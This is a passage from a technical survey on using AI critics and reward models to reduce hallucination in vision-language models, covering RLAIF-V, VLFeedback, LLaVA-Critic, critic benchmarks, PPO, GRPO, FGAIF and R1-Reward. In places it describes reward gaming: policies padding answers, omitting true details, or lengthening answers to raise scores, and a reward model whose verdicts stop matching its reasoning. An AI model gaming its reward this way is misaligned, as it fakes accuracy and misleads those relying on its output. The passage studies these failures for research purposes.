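Counting rejected claims favours B, which has one to A's two, but comparing the share of claims rejected favours A, with 20% to B's 25%. The same verdicts from the critic therefore produce opposite preferences, depending on which measure is used.

Yu and colleagues tried both rules and chose the count. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made with the count, compared with 83.3% for the share. After training on pairs made with the count, the model hallucinated in 13.3% of its answers on Object HalBench, compared with 27.1% for the share. On MHumanEval, the rates were 41.8% for the count and 53.4% for the share.

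Adding safe remarks to an answer can lower its share of rejected claims without removing an error. If answer B included four more remarks, such as that the street has a surface and the buildings have windows, its share would fall from 25% to 12.5%. A policy trained on pairs ranked by this share could learn to pad its answers.

Counting creates the opposite incentive. In the example, answer B wins although it has five fewer supported claims than A, so the policy learns to leave out five true details to avoid one false one. An answer with no factual claims gets 0, the highest possible score.

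The tests that favoured the count partly share its bias towards answers that say less. Object HalBench's response-level rate and MHumanEval both record whether an answer contains any hallucination, which favours shorter answers. AMBER's yes-or-no questions don't favour short descriptions, and on those the count's advantage was much smaller, with 79.9% accuracy against 78.1% for the share. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that using the count reduces errors, but weaker evidence that it makes the model better at perceiving the image. A test of object recall would help show how much of the improvement comes from saying less.

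RLAIF-V limits the damage with a length filter that keeps chosen and rejected answers about equally long on average. A pair like the one in the example could still remain if other pairs with longer chosen answers balance it out. Answers of equal length can also differ in how many facts they include, since one may contain more mood and opinion.

The limit of two pairs per prompt also stops a few prompts from dominating the data. Ten answers to one prompt can form up to 45 pairs, and without the limit, prompts where the policy's answers vary widely would contribute far more pairs than prompts where they are nearly alike.

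### How much the procedure matters

To test the effect of splitting answers into claims, Yu and colleagues kept the rest of their method and replaced the claim-by-claim check with overall scores. Both versions used the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, as the critic. They also tried the claim-by-claim check with a smaller critic, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM. Separately, they trained a model on the same amount of data from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V had labelled.

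The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first column of figures is the percentage of pairs on which people accepted the label. The next two are the response-level and mention-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench. The last two come from AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where F1 balances false alarms against missed cases.

| Source of the verdicts | Human agreement (%) | Answers with a hallucination (%) | False object mentions (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | AMBER F1 (%) |
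|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | – | 54.5 | 27.8 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Overall scores, 34B critic | 66.7 | 53.1 | 26.2 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Claim by claim, 34B critic | 96.7 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| Claim by claim, 12B critic | 90.0 | 33.0 | 17.5 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| VLFeedback scores from GPT-4V | 92.3 | 37.9 | 21.0 | 72.8 | 82.6 |

Training on the overall scores lowered the hallucination rate by only 1.4 points and left both AMBER figures unchanged. Checking individual claims with the same critic cut the rate by more than half. Even the 12B critic did much better checking individual claims than the 34B critic did giving overall scores, so the procedure mattered more than the size of the critic in this experiment.

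The overall scores were a weak baseline, however. Yu and colleagues used a prompt that awards up to three points for truthfulness: one if every object in the answer is in the image, one if the attributes and positions are right, and one if the relationships are right. An answer with one invented object loses the same point as an answer with five. A second prompt awards up to three points for helpfulness, which the claim-by-claim check doesn't measure. The experiment therefore changed the scale and the criteria as well as whether the answer was split into claims. A critic that listed and counted every error in the whole answer would have been a closer comparison.

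The comparison with the VLFeedback row doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure either, because VLFeedback's answers came from a pool of 12 models, whereas RLAIF-V's came from the policy itself. The source of the answers also has a large effect, so the lower hallucination rate of RLAIF-V's model doesn't prove that a 34B open critic judges better than GPT-4V.

Yu and colleagues counted a pair as agreed if people thought the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count as agreement. This raises every agreement figure in the column, as well as the figure that random labels would get. If people consider a share *t* of the pairs to be tied, random labels agree with them on all of those and half of the rest, or *t* + (1 − *t*)/2 of all pairs. With a third of the pairs tied, random labels would get 66.7%, the same as the overall scores. Li and colleagues found 76% agreement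 between GPT-4V and people on their own dataset, well below the 92.3% here, and the treatment of ties may explain part of the gap.

Each procedure was also judged on the pairs it produced, so a procedure that finds many ties and keeps only the clear cases can score high without being better at the difficult ones. The samples may have been small too, since 96.7%, 90.0%, 83.3% and 66.7% correspond to 29, 27, 25 and 20 out of 30. If there were only about 30 pairs per procedure, the gap between 96.7% and 92.3% is one or two pairs, but the gap between 96.7% and 66.7% is still substantial.

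The absolute hallucination rates can be compared only within one experiment. The same method, claim-by-claim checking with the count, gave 20.6% in this comparison and 13.3% in the one between the count and the share.

### Second opinions and repaired pairs

Later projects still check small claims but add safeguards against a critic's mistakes. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) turns each answer into a scene graph, a structured list of the objects it mentions, their attributes and the relations between them. Two models check each item independently, and the item receives a label only if they agree. If the verdict on an object remains ambiguous, models from Qwen3-VL, a family of open VLMs released in 2025, check it again. Two Qwen3-VL models also check the attributes and relations.

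A second critic helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each critic misjudges 10% of claims and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of claims and both are wrong on 1%. They disagree on the remaining 18%, which get no label. The error rate among labelled claims falls from 10% to about 1.2%. The improvement is much smaller if both critics overlook the same small objects, and two models from the same family probably share many errors.

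*Aligning with Your Own Voice* uses the labels to correct the policy's answer and then adds detail to it. The added detail addresses the problem of counting, since the corrected answer doesn't have to be shorter than the original.

A mistake can also survive in the finished pair. It does more harm in the chosen answer, where it teaches the policy to hallucinate, than in the rejected answer, which is supposed to contain false statements. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) therefore checks the pairs and repairs those that fail by changing only the chosen answer, leaving the rejected answer and its severity score as they were. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then checks each repaired pair again, and only those it approves join the training data.

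None of these checks removes a preference for a certain style. Wadhawan and colleagues argue that earlier work on AI-generated preferences paid too little attention to differences in style and length between chosen and rejected answers.

### What the verdicts cost

Li and colleagues paid about $0.0003 for each GPT-4V score. Each sample has four answers with three scores each, which comes to $0.0036, and they round this to $0.004. At that price, scoring the answers to all 82,400 prompts cost roughly $300.

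They describe this as about 1/45 of the cost of human annotation, but their table doesn't support that ratio. It lists $0.5 per sample for LLaVA-RLHF's human labels and $0.004 for VLFeedback, a ratio of 125 to 1. Sun and colleagues spent about $3,000 on 10,000 human comparisons, or $0.30 each, which would make the ratio 75 to 1. The units also differ, since a VLFeedback sample covers four answers on three criteria and a LLaVA-RLHF sample is a single comparison. AI labels were far cheaper on any of these calculations.

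Comparing each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of critic runs, to *K*(*K* − 1) per prompt for *K* answers. Five answers need 20 runs, and ten need 90. An open critic such as LLaVA-Critic is free to use, but each run still takes compute.

In claim-by-claim checking, the number of questions grows with the length of the answers. Five answers with eight claims each require 40 questions to the critic, plus the work of splitting the answers and writing the questions. Each question takes little compute because the researchers read only the probabilities of the first word of the reply. RLAIF-V's data collection took 48 hours on eight processors for 16,000 prompts, or nearly a minute and a half of processor time per prompt, including generating the answers.

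Researchers can train on pairs that others have published instead of generating their own. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used the RLAIF-V and RLHF-V datasets in experiments with LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The drawback is that such pairs are not on-policy for the model being trained.

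## Choosing a critic and checking its judgement

A careful procedure makes the critic's task easier, but its judgements still depend on what it can detect in the image. Researchers have used proprietary models, open models, specially trained models, and the model being trained as critics. None is reliable enough to use unchecked, and a wrong judgement looks the same as a right one in the finished data.

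### Proprietary and open models

A strong proprietary model needs no extra training and can follow long guidelines, which made GPT-4V an obvious choice for VLFeedback. But developers must pay for more grading whenever the policy produces new answers. Xiong and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o as the critic for three rounds of their training would cost about $690. Providers also withdraw old models. The same researchers had to grade MMHal-Bench with a different version of GPT-4 because OpenAI no longer offered the original.

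An open model avoids both problems, and it can be a useful critic even if the policy eventually writes better answers than it does. In the main RLAIF-V experiment, LLaVA-NeXT judged the answers of the policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B. After four rounds, Yu and colleagues found hallucinations in 10.5% of the policy's answers on Object HalBench, against 12.6% of the critic's own. On MHumanEval, the figures were 44.5% and 53.4%. The policy overtook its critic only in avoiding false statements, which is what the critic had judged. On MMStar, a test of general ability, the critic scored 51.6 and the policy 35.4.

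### Training a model to judge

About 72,800 of LLaVA-Critic's 113,000 training examples teach it to score a single answer. To make these, Xiong and colleagues took grading instructions from seven existing benchmarks, applied them to answers from VLFeedback and other sources, and used GPT-4o to generate the scores and the reasons for them.

The other 40,100 examples ask which of two answers is better. VLFeedback provided 20,000 pairs whose average scores differed by more than 0.6 and 5,000 ties. The remaining 15,100 came from human annotators, with 9,400 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF and 5,700 corrected pairs from RLHF-V. OpenAI's models therefore supplied about 87% of the verdicts in the full dataset. GPT-4o also wrote the reasons for the human verdicts, so they may differ from the annotators' own reasons.

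The researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, to reproduce both the verdict and the reason. They then tested it on about 2,000 human comparisons from WildVision Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark whose tasks and prompts were not in the training data. The table shows how often each critic made the same choice as people.

| Critic | WildVision, without ties (%) | WildVision, with ties (%) | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without ties (%) |
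|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.0 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 72.2 | 59.6 | 68.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 70.8 | 59.4 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 73.6 | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4V | 73.3 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 61.7 | 73.6 |

The 72B critic's lead over GPT-4o in the first column is four pairs at most, so the two are about equal there. GPT-4o does slightly better in the other columns. Training helped the 7B model much more than the 72B model, which already judged fairly well. Before training, the 7B model often gave the same verdict regardless of the answer, such as a "tie" on WildVision or a score of 6 on MMHal-Bench.

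LLaVA-Critic predicts GPT-4o's scores better than it predicts human scores. The 7B critic's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with GPT-4o's on seven benchmarks (1 would be perfect), but only 0.31 with human scores on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tests differ, but the second matters more when choosing a critic to reflect human judgement.

### The policy as its own critic

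In RLAIF-V's most demanding experiment, the 12B OmniLMM wrote the answers and also checked their claims. After four rounds, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench had fallen from 19.4% to 4.5%. On MHumanEval it fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, or from 77 faulty answers out of 146 to 52. Its MMStar score rose slightly, from 39.7 to 40.9.

A model can learn from its own verdicts even though they contain no knowledge it lacked, probably because checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description. When the model is asked only "Is there a cup of tea?", it has one thing to look for, and no surrounding description makes the cup a likely continuation. Training on the verdicts then carries the accuracy of these short answers over to the long descriptions.

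The check doesn't have to be perfect either. If one description has no errors and the critic misses the invented cup in the other, the two tie and don't form a preference pair. The missed error makes the dataset smaller but doesn't add a wrong preference to it.

A model that checks its own answers will miss an error if it makes the same mistake when checking. OmniLMM was fairly accurate to begin with, so its results don't show that a weak model could improve itself as much.

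Whole-answer verdicts can also work when a model judges its own answers. As a baseline for LLaVA-Critic, Xiong and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision-7B do this without critic training. Training on those judgements raised its score on the WildVision benchmark from 54.0 to 66.6, close to the 67.3 it reached with LLaVA-Critic-7B as the judge. On MMHal-Bench its score rose from 3.19 to 3.79, compared with 3.91 using the trained critic. These gains are surprising because the model without critic training agreed with people much less often. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers kept only the best and worst of five answers after repeated comparisons, which would have cancelled out many individual mistakes.

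Two other methods also rely mainly on the policy's own judgement. SIMA prompts the policy with criteria for comparing its own answers. CSR scores candidate sentences as the policy writes them and adjusts the scores with CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, neither method changed the MMHal-Bench score much from its value of 1.94 before training. SIMA scored 1.81 and CSR scored 1.96, while RLAIF-V, which uses a larger outside critic, reached 3.04. But RLAIF-V also lowered the MM-Vet score for general ability from 31.1 to 26.7, while CSR raised it to 33.9.

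### What 76% agreement means

For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues had people compare the overall quality of the answers in 200 randomly chosen pairs, using the same guidelines as GPT-4V. People agreed with GPT-4V 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. On another 200 pairs, from the red-teaming prompts, people agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with each other 69% of the time.

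This is good evidence that GPT-4V could serve as one more annotator on that dataset. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a small difference between GPT-4V and people could have gone unnoticed.

GPT-4V's mistakes may still differ from people's. Suppose every pair has a correct label and each human rater independently picks it 86% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of pairs. A majority vote of three raters would be right about 95% of the time, because they rarely make the same mistake. Asking GPT-4V three times doesn't help if it misses the same white-framed clock every time. Similarly, scattered errors in a large training dataset partly cancel out, but the policy learns to repeat errors that consistently go in one direction.

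The 76% also applies only to pairs like those in the sample. The answers came from 12 models of very different quality, so many of the comparisons must have been easy. Two answers from the same policy are usually closer in quality, so the same critic may do worse on them. And because people judged overall quality, the figure is weak evidence of how reliably GPT-4V detects false statements.

### How critics do on harder pairs

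For *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs that critics get wrong. For general questions and hallucination, they had four small VLMs judge pairs from existing datasets and kept only those that all four misjudged. People then checked the labels and threw out ambiguous cases. With reasoning problems added, the benchmark has 1,250 pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 67.2% of them, GPT-4o on 65.8% and the open Qwen2-VL-72B on 39.5%.

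A critic can score below 50% on this benchmark and still do better than a coin toss in ordinary use. The filter selected pairs that mislead small models, and a larger model with similar weaknesses will fail on them too. On randomly selected pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%. The benchmark is useful for ranking critics, but not for estimating how many labels in a normal dataset are wrong.

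The ranking does seem to predict how much a critic helps in practice. The researchers had six critics choose the best of eight answers to exam questions with images, and critics with higher benchmark scores generally brought larger gains in accuracy. With GPT-4o as the critic, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. But a strong critic may be able to solve the exam question itself, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold for choosing between descriptions.

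Li and colleagues conclude that critics fail mainly at basic perception. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of pairs that tested whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But the benchmark included perception pairs only if four small models misjudged them, and it didn't apply this filter to reasoning pairs. This difference in selection alone could produce a gap like this.

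*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) does not use that filter, and its results are almost the opposite. It tested critics from December 2024 and earlier on 5,211 pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions about an image | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 51.8 |
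| Long answers, correct or incorrect | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 53.3 |
| Specialist knowledge | 73.9 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 50.5 |
| Mathematics | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 53.5 |
| Code | 65.1 | 55.5 | 62.1 | 49.3 |
| Social bias | 76.8 | 94.5 | 74.8 | 20.1 |
| Hateful content | 60.6 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| All tasks | 72.0 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 48.9 |

Short visual questions are among the easiest in the table, although their wrong answers were often another option from a multiple-choice list. The second row is closest to most preference data for VLMs, and no critic in the table exceeds 64% on it. The same models do far better when they have only one short answer to verify, which fits the case for checking claims separately. LLaVA-1.5-13B is close to chance on nearly everything. It falls well below chance on the bias questions because it tends to accept answers such as "rich" or "poor" about a stranger in a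 photograph, when the right answer is "unclear".

Yu and colleagues provide separate evidence that critics are limited by how well they perceive images. They found that GPT-4V regularly misjudged which objects were in an image and how many there were. For their own benchmark, they instead gave a text-only GPT-4 a description of each image that people had corrected and extended. These descriptions averaged 706 words. People accepted 96 of 100 of GPT-4's verdicts.

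The models in these two benchmarks are now old. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with LLaVA-Critic, tested critics as recent as GPT-5. Its critics gave a separate verdict on each criterion, because the more expressive of two answers may also be the less accurate. It excluded pairs on which three strong models had agreed about overall quality, so the remaining pairs are harder than average. The table covers open-ended prompts, such as requests for a description, and again gives the percentage of verdicts that matched people's.

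| Critic | No false statements | Expressiveness | Average of five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.7 | 58.6 | 68.5 |
| o3 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| o4-mini | 65.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 76.2 | 69.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 63.0 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (open) | 43.1 | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B (open) | 29.8 | 50.3 | 45.7 |

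Although GPT-5 and GPT-4o have nearly the same average score, GPT-5 is ten points better at spotting the answer with fewer false statements. This makes it clearly the better choice for reducing hallucination.

On Multi-Crit, LLaVA-Critic-7B did worse than the model it started from, and on false statements it picked the wrong answer 70% of the time. It was trained to judge overall quality, so it may give similar verdicts whatever the criterion. On VL-RewardBench, the same kind of training raised accuracy by 14.7 points when the critic scored answers one at a time and by 9.2 points when it compared them. A trained critic can therefore be a poor choice for judging a single criterion even if training made it better at judging overall preferences. Three later critics built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including LLaVA-Critic-R1, showed no consistent gain on Multi-Crit either, although all three got better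 at judging how well an answer refers to visible details.

No critic got every criterion right on more than 32.8% of the open-ended prompts. This figure understates how well critics judge individual criteria, because each prompt has 3.3 on average. A critic that judged each criterion correctly 70% of the time would get them all right on about 30% of prompts, if its errors were unrelated. On reasoning tasks, the best result was 53.2%. Current models may do better, but their scores on general tests won't show whether they are better at judging the criterion that matters for a given dataset.

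### Known biases

**Answer order.** VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench both randomise the order of the two answers, so that a critic's preference for one position doesn't systematically raise or lower its score. But accuracy doesn't measure how often the critic would change its verdict if the answers were swapped. A critic that picks the first answer regardless of quality on 30% of pairs, and is right on all the others, would still score 85%.

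Having a critic judge the same pair several times, with the responses in random order, and taking the majority vote helps only some critics. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o's average across the three task types rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. With five votes, Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6. Voting reduces random variation, so if a critic tends towards the wrong answer on a difficult pair, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

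**Length.** In VLFeedback, Li and colleagues gave no rate for GPT-4V's suspected preference for wordy answers. Yu and colleagues measured a bias toward shorter answers when they used the trained RLAIF-V 12B model to pick the best of 64 answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B. They scored each answer by how much more probable the 12B model's training had made it, and the winners were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. The score is a sum over tokens, so it depends on length. When the researchers divided it by the number of tokens, the winners were 3.9 words longer than ordinary samples, a smaller bias in the opposite direction.

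**Style.** Confident or polished wording may also sway a critic. None of the figures above isolates this effect, but Multi-Crit shows that judging style and judging truth are separate skills. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the 25 models on expressiveness but ten points less accurate on false statements. A critic like this could reward good writing when it should be checking facts.

In VLFeedback, GPT-4V gave its own answers the highest average score. They may well have deserved it, but we can't tell from the average whether GPT-4V favoured its own answers. To check, people would have to judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

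A critic can often guess the better answer without using the image, because the worse one may contradict itself, mention an unlikely object, or read like the work of a weaker model. Ordinary accuracy includes these correct guesses. If a critic is right on 76% of pairs with the image and 70% without it, the image adds only six points, and the critic will be of little use against plausible inventions such as the cup of tea.

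### Auditing a critic before use

The benchmark studies offer tested ways of collecting human labels, and a few extra runs of the critic can expose most of the biases above. Combined, they make a practical audit:

1. **Draw a sample from the real data.** Use the prompts and the policy that will produce the training pairs. Include every type of task, such as long descriptions, counting and reading text, and don't leave out the close calls.
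2. **Have three people label each pair without seeing the critic's verdict.** Ask about one criterion at a time, and allow ties. In Multi-Crit, Xiong and colleagues first had all their annotators label the same 20 examples and discuss the differences. Yasunaga and colleagues told theirs to concentrate on major errors and omissions, which, with other clarifications, raised the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%.
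3. **Run the critic in both orders.** Count how often the verdict changes, and calculate accuracy separately for the pairs on which it stays the same.
4. **Take the image away.** Replace it with a blank one and repeat the run. Accuracy should fall towards 50% on pairs that differ only in visual facts. If it barely moves, the critic is judging the text.
5. **Swap in the wrong image.** This works best for critics that score single answers or check claims. A description of a cat should get a very low faithfulness score next to a photograph of a bus, and the critic should answer "no" to most questions about the cat.
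6. **Test length and style.** Compare accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. Then rewrite some false answers in a more confident tone, keeping the facts the same, and see whether the verdicts change.
7. **Report errors by task and by type.** For claim checks, count false claims accepted and true claims rejected separately. Compare the critic's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other on the same task.

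The third step can improve the data as well as test the critic. Suppose 200 pairs have clear human labels, and the critic gives the same verdict in both orders on 160 of them. It is right on 132 of those 160, or 82.5%. On the other 40 it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its average accuracy over all 200 pairs is (132 + 20)/200 = 76%. Dropping the 40 inconsistent pairs would cut the share of wrong labels from 24% to 17.5%, but it would also remove a fifth of the data.

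Measuring a critic's accuracy on each task takes more labels than measuring its overall accuracy. For a critic that is right about 75% of the time, 300 pairs give a margin of error of about five percentage points. With only 50 pairs on counting, the margin for that task is about twelve points, and about 150 pairs per task would reduce it to seven. Annotators for VL-RewardBench needed about 65 seconds per pair. At that speed, three people could each label all 300 pairs in a little over 16 hours of combined work.

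If the critic fails on only one task, researchers can keep it for the others and use claim-by-claim checks, a different critic or human labels for that task. They should repeat at least a small version of the audit after each training round, because the policy's answers change and the remaining errors may be ones the critic is worse at detecting.

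## Training a reward model and optimising against it

Once researchers trust a critic's verdicts, they can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, as DPO does, or train a reward model on them first. The policy then generates new answers during training and learns from the reward model's scores. This takes more computation but provides feedback on answers that the critic never judged. However, the reward model is more likely to misjudge those answers, and training pushes the policy towards the ones it overrates.

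### Turning verdicts into a score

A reward model for images usually starts as a copy of a VLM. Sun and colleagues added a linear layer that converts the model's internal vector for the last token of an answer into one number, the reward.

The critic's verdicts don't contain such numbers. They only show which answer won. The Bradley-Terry model links the two by assuming that every answer has a reward *r* and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

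*P*(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, it gives 0.5 when the rewards are equal and a value close to 1 when the chosen response's reward is much higher. The loss for each pair is −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

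Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the critic had preferred the other answer, the loss would be −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training would change the two rewards more. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a reward has no meaning on its own. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same losses.

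The formula also shows how the critic's mistakes affect the reward model. If the critic picks the more accurate answer in 76% of a large group of similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts 76%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.15. The accurate answers still score higher, but by less than they should. If the critic is wrong on 60% of pairs where the correct answer depends on a small object, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher in such cases.

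### Training the policy against the score

Simply maximising the reward would let the policy drift into strange text that happens to score well. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty. For an answer *y* to an image and prompt, the quantity to maximise is

*r*(*y*) − β log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*))

where *P* is the policy, *Q* is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models.

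For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 148 times as likely as the reference model to write an answer with a reward of 1.2. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the net value is 0.7. An answer with a reward of 0.9 and an unchanged probability is worth more, because it has no penalty.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common way to do this training. The policy writes answers, and the algorithm estimates an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the result was than expected. A separate network, the value model, predicts the expected result. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep each update small, PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If ε is 0.2,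 a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain in that update once its probability has risen by 20%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *R1-Reward* that clipping does not limit the loss when a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen sharply. In their example, a token with an advantage of −1 goes from a log probability of −10 to −0.1. Its loss is about 19,930, which can destabilise training.

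Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 have advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all the rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the group. If nearly all are equal, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it can make an outlier's advantage very large. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and a single 0, the 0 gets an advantage of about −16. Their algorithm ignores any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean.

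PPO needs a lot of memory because it uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model. Sun and colleagues fitted all four onto one processor by training only a small set of added parameters in each. GRPO needs less memory because it doesn't use a value model.

### Giving the reward model facts that the policy lacks

LLaVA-RLHF's reward model shared the policy's weak perception, so Sun and colleagues also gave it text about the image, a method they call factually augmented RLHF. For photographs from COCO, the text is five captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, it is three written explanations of the right answer. The reward model receives this text both when it learns from the preference pairs and when it scores new answers, while the policy gets only the image and the question.

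Suppose the policy invents a cup of tea in an image whose five captions mention a cat, a windowsill and a plant but no tea. A reward model that sees the captions can detect the error by comparing two pieces of text, which language models do well. This makes inventing objects a less reliable way for the policy to raise its reward. However, the captions are short, so a detail that none of them mentions may still be true.

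Sun and colleagues also subtracted points for long answers and for wrong choices on questions with a known answer. They tested this design on a 7B policy with a 13B reward model. Ordinary RLHF raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades general helpfulness, from 86.3 to 93.4, but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. They attributed this to the policy having learned to increase its reward with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Their design scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench.

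That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, since the augmented version also included the two penalties. The gain is also modest, at 0.3 on a test with 96 questions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more recent method, *ContextRL*, that also gives the reward model extra information, in the form of complete reference solutions.

### Scoring each part of an answer: FGAIF

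A single score for a long description doesn't show which words earned or lost it. PPO has to work that out over many samples. Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, short for fine-grained AI feedback, score each part of an answer separately and use a different reward model for each kind of error:

1. The policy describes 3,500 COCO images. The researchers split each description into segments, which are sentences or parts of sentences.
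2. ChatGPT lists the atomic claims in each segment under three headings: which objects exist, what attributes they have, and how they relate to each other.
3. LLaVA-1.5 checks every claim against the image. For each heading, a segment gets the label 1 if any claim is false, 0 if all are true, and 2 if there are no claims.
4. The researchers train three reward models, one per heading, to predict these labels at the last token of each segment.
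5. The policy describes 14,000 more images. At the end of each segment, it receives minus the weighted sum of the three models' outputs, and PPO trains it on these rewards.

There are no preference pairs here, so the reward models don't use Bradley-Terry. They are classifiers that learn to recognise errors.

Suppose each reward model returns 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and all weights are 1. In the description of the cat, the segment "beside a potted plant and a steaming cup of tea" gets −3 because it contains three errors: the cup doesn't exist, it can't be steaming, and the cat isn't next to it. The segments before and after it get 0. A single score for the whole description would also have penalised the true statement about the rain.

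Jing and Du started from the same 7B base model as LLaVA-RLHF and removed parts of the method in turn. The table also includes results for POPE, which has 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Lower values are better for CHAIR and the hallucination rate.

| Version | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
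| No reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 7.0 | 81.0 | 1.76 | 67 |
| One overall reward model | 4.7 | 7.0 | 81.4 | 2.41 | 60 |
| Without the object model | 4.7 | 6.8 | 81.5 | 2.31 | 56 |
| Without the attribute model | 4.1 | 6.3 | 82.4 | 2.56 | 45 |
| Without the relation model | 4.2 | 6.4 | 82.6 | 2.64 | 44 |
| All three models | 3.9 | 6.2 | 83.4 | 3.09 | 36 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-7B, for comparison | 4.6 | 7.0 | 81.5 | 2.04 | 68 |

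On MMHal-Bench, the full method cut the number of answers with a hallucination from about 64 to 35 out of 96. The policy was trained only on COCO photographs with the prompt "Describe this image in detail", while MMHal-Bench has other images and many kinds of question, so the improvement seems to generalise beyond the training setup. Shorter answers don't explain the lead over LLaVA-RLHF, because the two models' descriptions had similar average lengths (60.2 and 58.8). The object model contributed the most.

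The gains on the other tests are much smaller. CHAIR-i fell by less than one point, and Jing and Du didn't report object recall. Their single reward model followed Sun and colleagues' design, which scores whole answers, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from separating the kinds of error or from scoring each segment. FGAIF also did worse than LLaVA-RLHF-7B on the hardest POPE questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. It was right 79.6% of the time and LLaVA-RLHF-7B 80.7%, although Jing and Du state that FGAIF is better on all metrics.

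### Reward models that write a reason first

The reward models described so far return a number without an explanation. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning about the image before giving a verdict, so the reasoning can inform the verdict and people can check why an answer lost.

Zhang and colleagues trained such a model, R1-Reward, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o first wrote example reasoning for the pairs, and the model learned to imitate it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged at its first attempt, rewarding the model when its verdict matched the label in the data.

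Rewarding only the verdict caused an odd failure. The model would argue that the second answer was better and then choose the first. If the choice happened to match the label, training reinforced the mismatch, and the reasoning stopped having any connection with the verdict. Zhang and colleagues had another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B check whether the two agreed and used this formula:

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

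Because consistency is multiplied by the result, a consistent argument for the wrong answer earns nothing extra.

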